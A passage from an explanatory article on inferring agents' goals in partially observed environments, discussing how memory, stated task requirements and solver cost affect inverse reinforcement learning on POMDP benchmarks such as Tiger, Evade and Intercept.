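| Evade | 2,081 | 1,089 | 97.30 | 26.25 | 97.30 | 3,600 |
| Avoid, larger grid | 19,797 | 3,164 | 9.72 | 3,503 | No policy | 3,600 |
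| Evade, larger grid | 36,361 | 18,383 | 94.97 | 3,600 | No policy | 3,600 |

The maze shows how memory affects the value of information. An agent without memory acts only on the walls it can currently see, and earns much less than SARSOP's policy. Giving it ten memory states recovers most of the difference but makes the problem larger, because every combination of place and memory counts as a separate state.

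In Tiger with an exit, an agent without memory would leave at once without listening, because it can act only on its latest sound and so can never be more than 85% sure which door is safe. Five memory states are enough to track the lead and earn 5.16. An observer who assumed the agent had too little memory would have to explain its listening in some other way, such as by supposing that it likes the sound.

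In Intercept, the policies without memory do as well as SARSOP's. This suggests the agent rarely needs to remember what it saw. So success on these larger problems is weak evidence that the planner could handle a long search.

Djeumou and colleagues can also tell the observer part of the task in advance, for example that the agent must be likely to reach the exit undetected. In Avoid, their method learned the task well with such a statement but failed to learn it without one. They also tested the method on a simulated ground robot in a village, with 3,350 states and ten demonstrations by a person steering the robot. The demonstrator often drove over gravel, and the robot learned to avoid it only when the researchers stated that requirement. Stating requirements is useful for training a robot, but an observer trying to discover an agent's goals may not know them in advance.

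A learner can also do worse when the demonstrator knows more than it does. When the expert in the maze could see everything but the learner could not, a learner without memory or a stated task did 57% worse. The expert already knew the way, so it never showed the learner how to find it. Memory reduced the loss to 18%, and a stated task almost eliminated it.

### Hard in theory, and in practice?

The theorems describe the worst case, and many problems are much easier. Ten sounds in Tiger have 1,024 possible sequences but lead to only 11 beliefs, because the belief depends only on how many more sounds came from one side than the other. SARSOP took a tenth of a second on Obstacle, which has 627 states. The agents being observed may face problems of this kind.

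The number of states in a POMDP is a poor guide to how long it takes to solve. Intercept has about twice as many states as Obstacle, but the solver SARSOP took 137 times as long on it. Allowing the agent to slip made SARSOP take nearly six times as long without changing the number of states. Approximation does not always remove the difficulty. Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed in 2001 that, for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time methods are unlikely to guarantee a policy close to the best.

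Inference becomes slow even with a fairly fast planner when the observer has to run the planner for every hypothesis. Solving the 1,715 POMDPs in the food-truck example would take about three minutes at SARSOP's speed on Obstacle, almost 39 hours at its speed on Intercept with slipping, and more than 71 days at an hour each. Djeumou and colleagues solve the forward problem again each time they adjust the reward. If each solution took as long as those in the table, a hundred adjustments would take about 44 minutes on the smaller version of Evade and more than four days on the larger one.

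IRL can be applied at a much larger scale when the problem is fully observed. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published real-world use of IRL learned route preferences for Google Maps from 110 million trips, with 360 million parameters. Such a model does not represent a driver who takes a detour to see whether a road is open.

Recent work on solvers has made the forward problem easier without removing observations from it. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives solvers better upper limits on what an agent can achieve, which helps them rule out unpromising plans sooner. Laouar and colleagues' comparison of closed-loop and open-loop planning suggests that a planner can also reduce computation by safely ignoring observations at beliefs where they have little value. An inverse method could use either idea for each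 hypothesis it tests.

Inverse methods for household scenes have mostly replaced the planner with a language model. In AutoToM, Zhang and colleagues also reduce computation by modeling only the mental variables a question seems to require, and revising the selection if necessary. If the selection leaves out the person's beliefs, the model cannot explain why they stopped to look.
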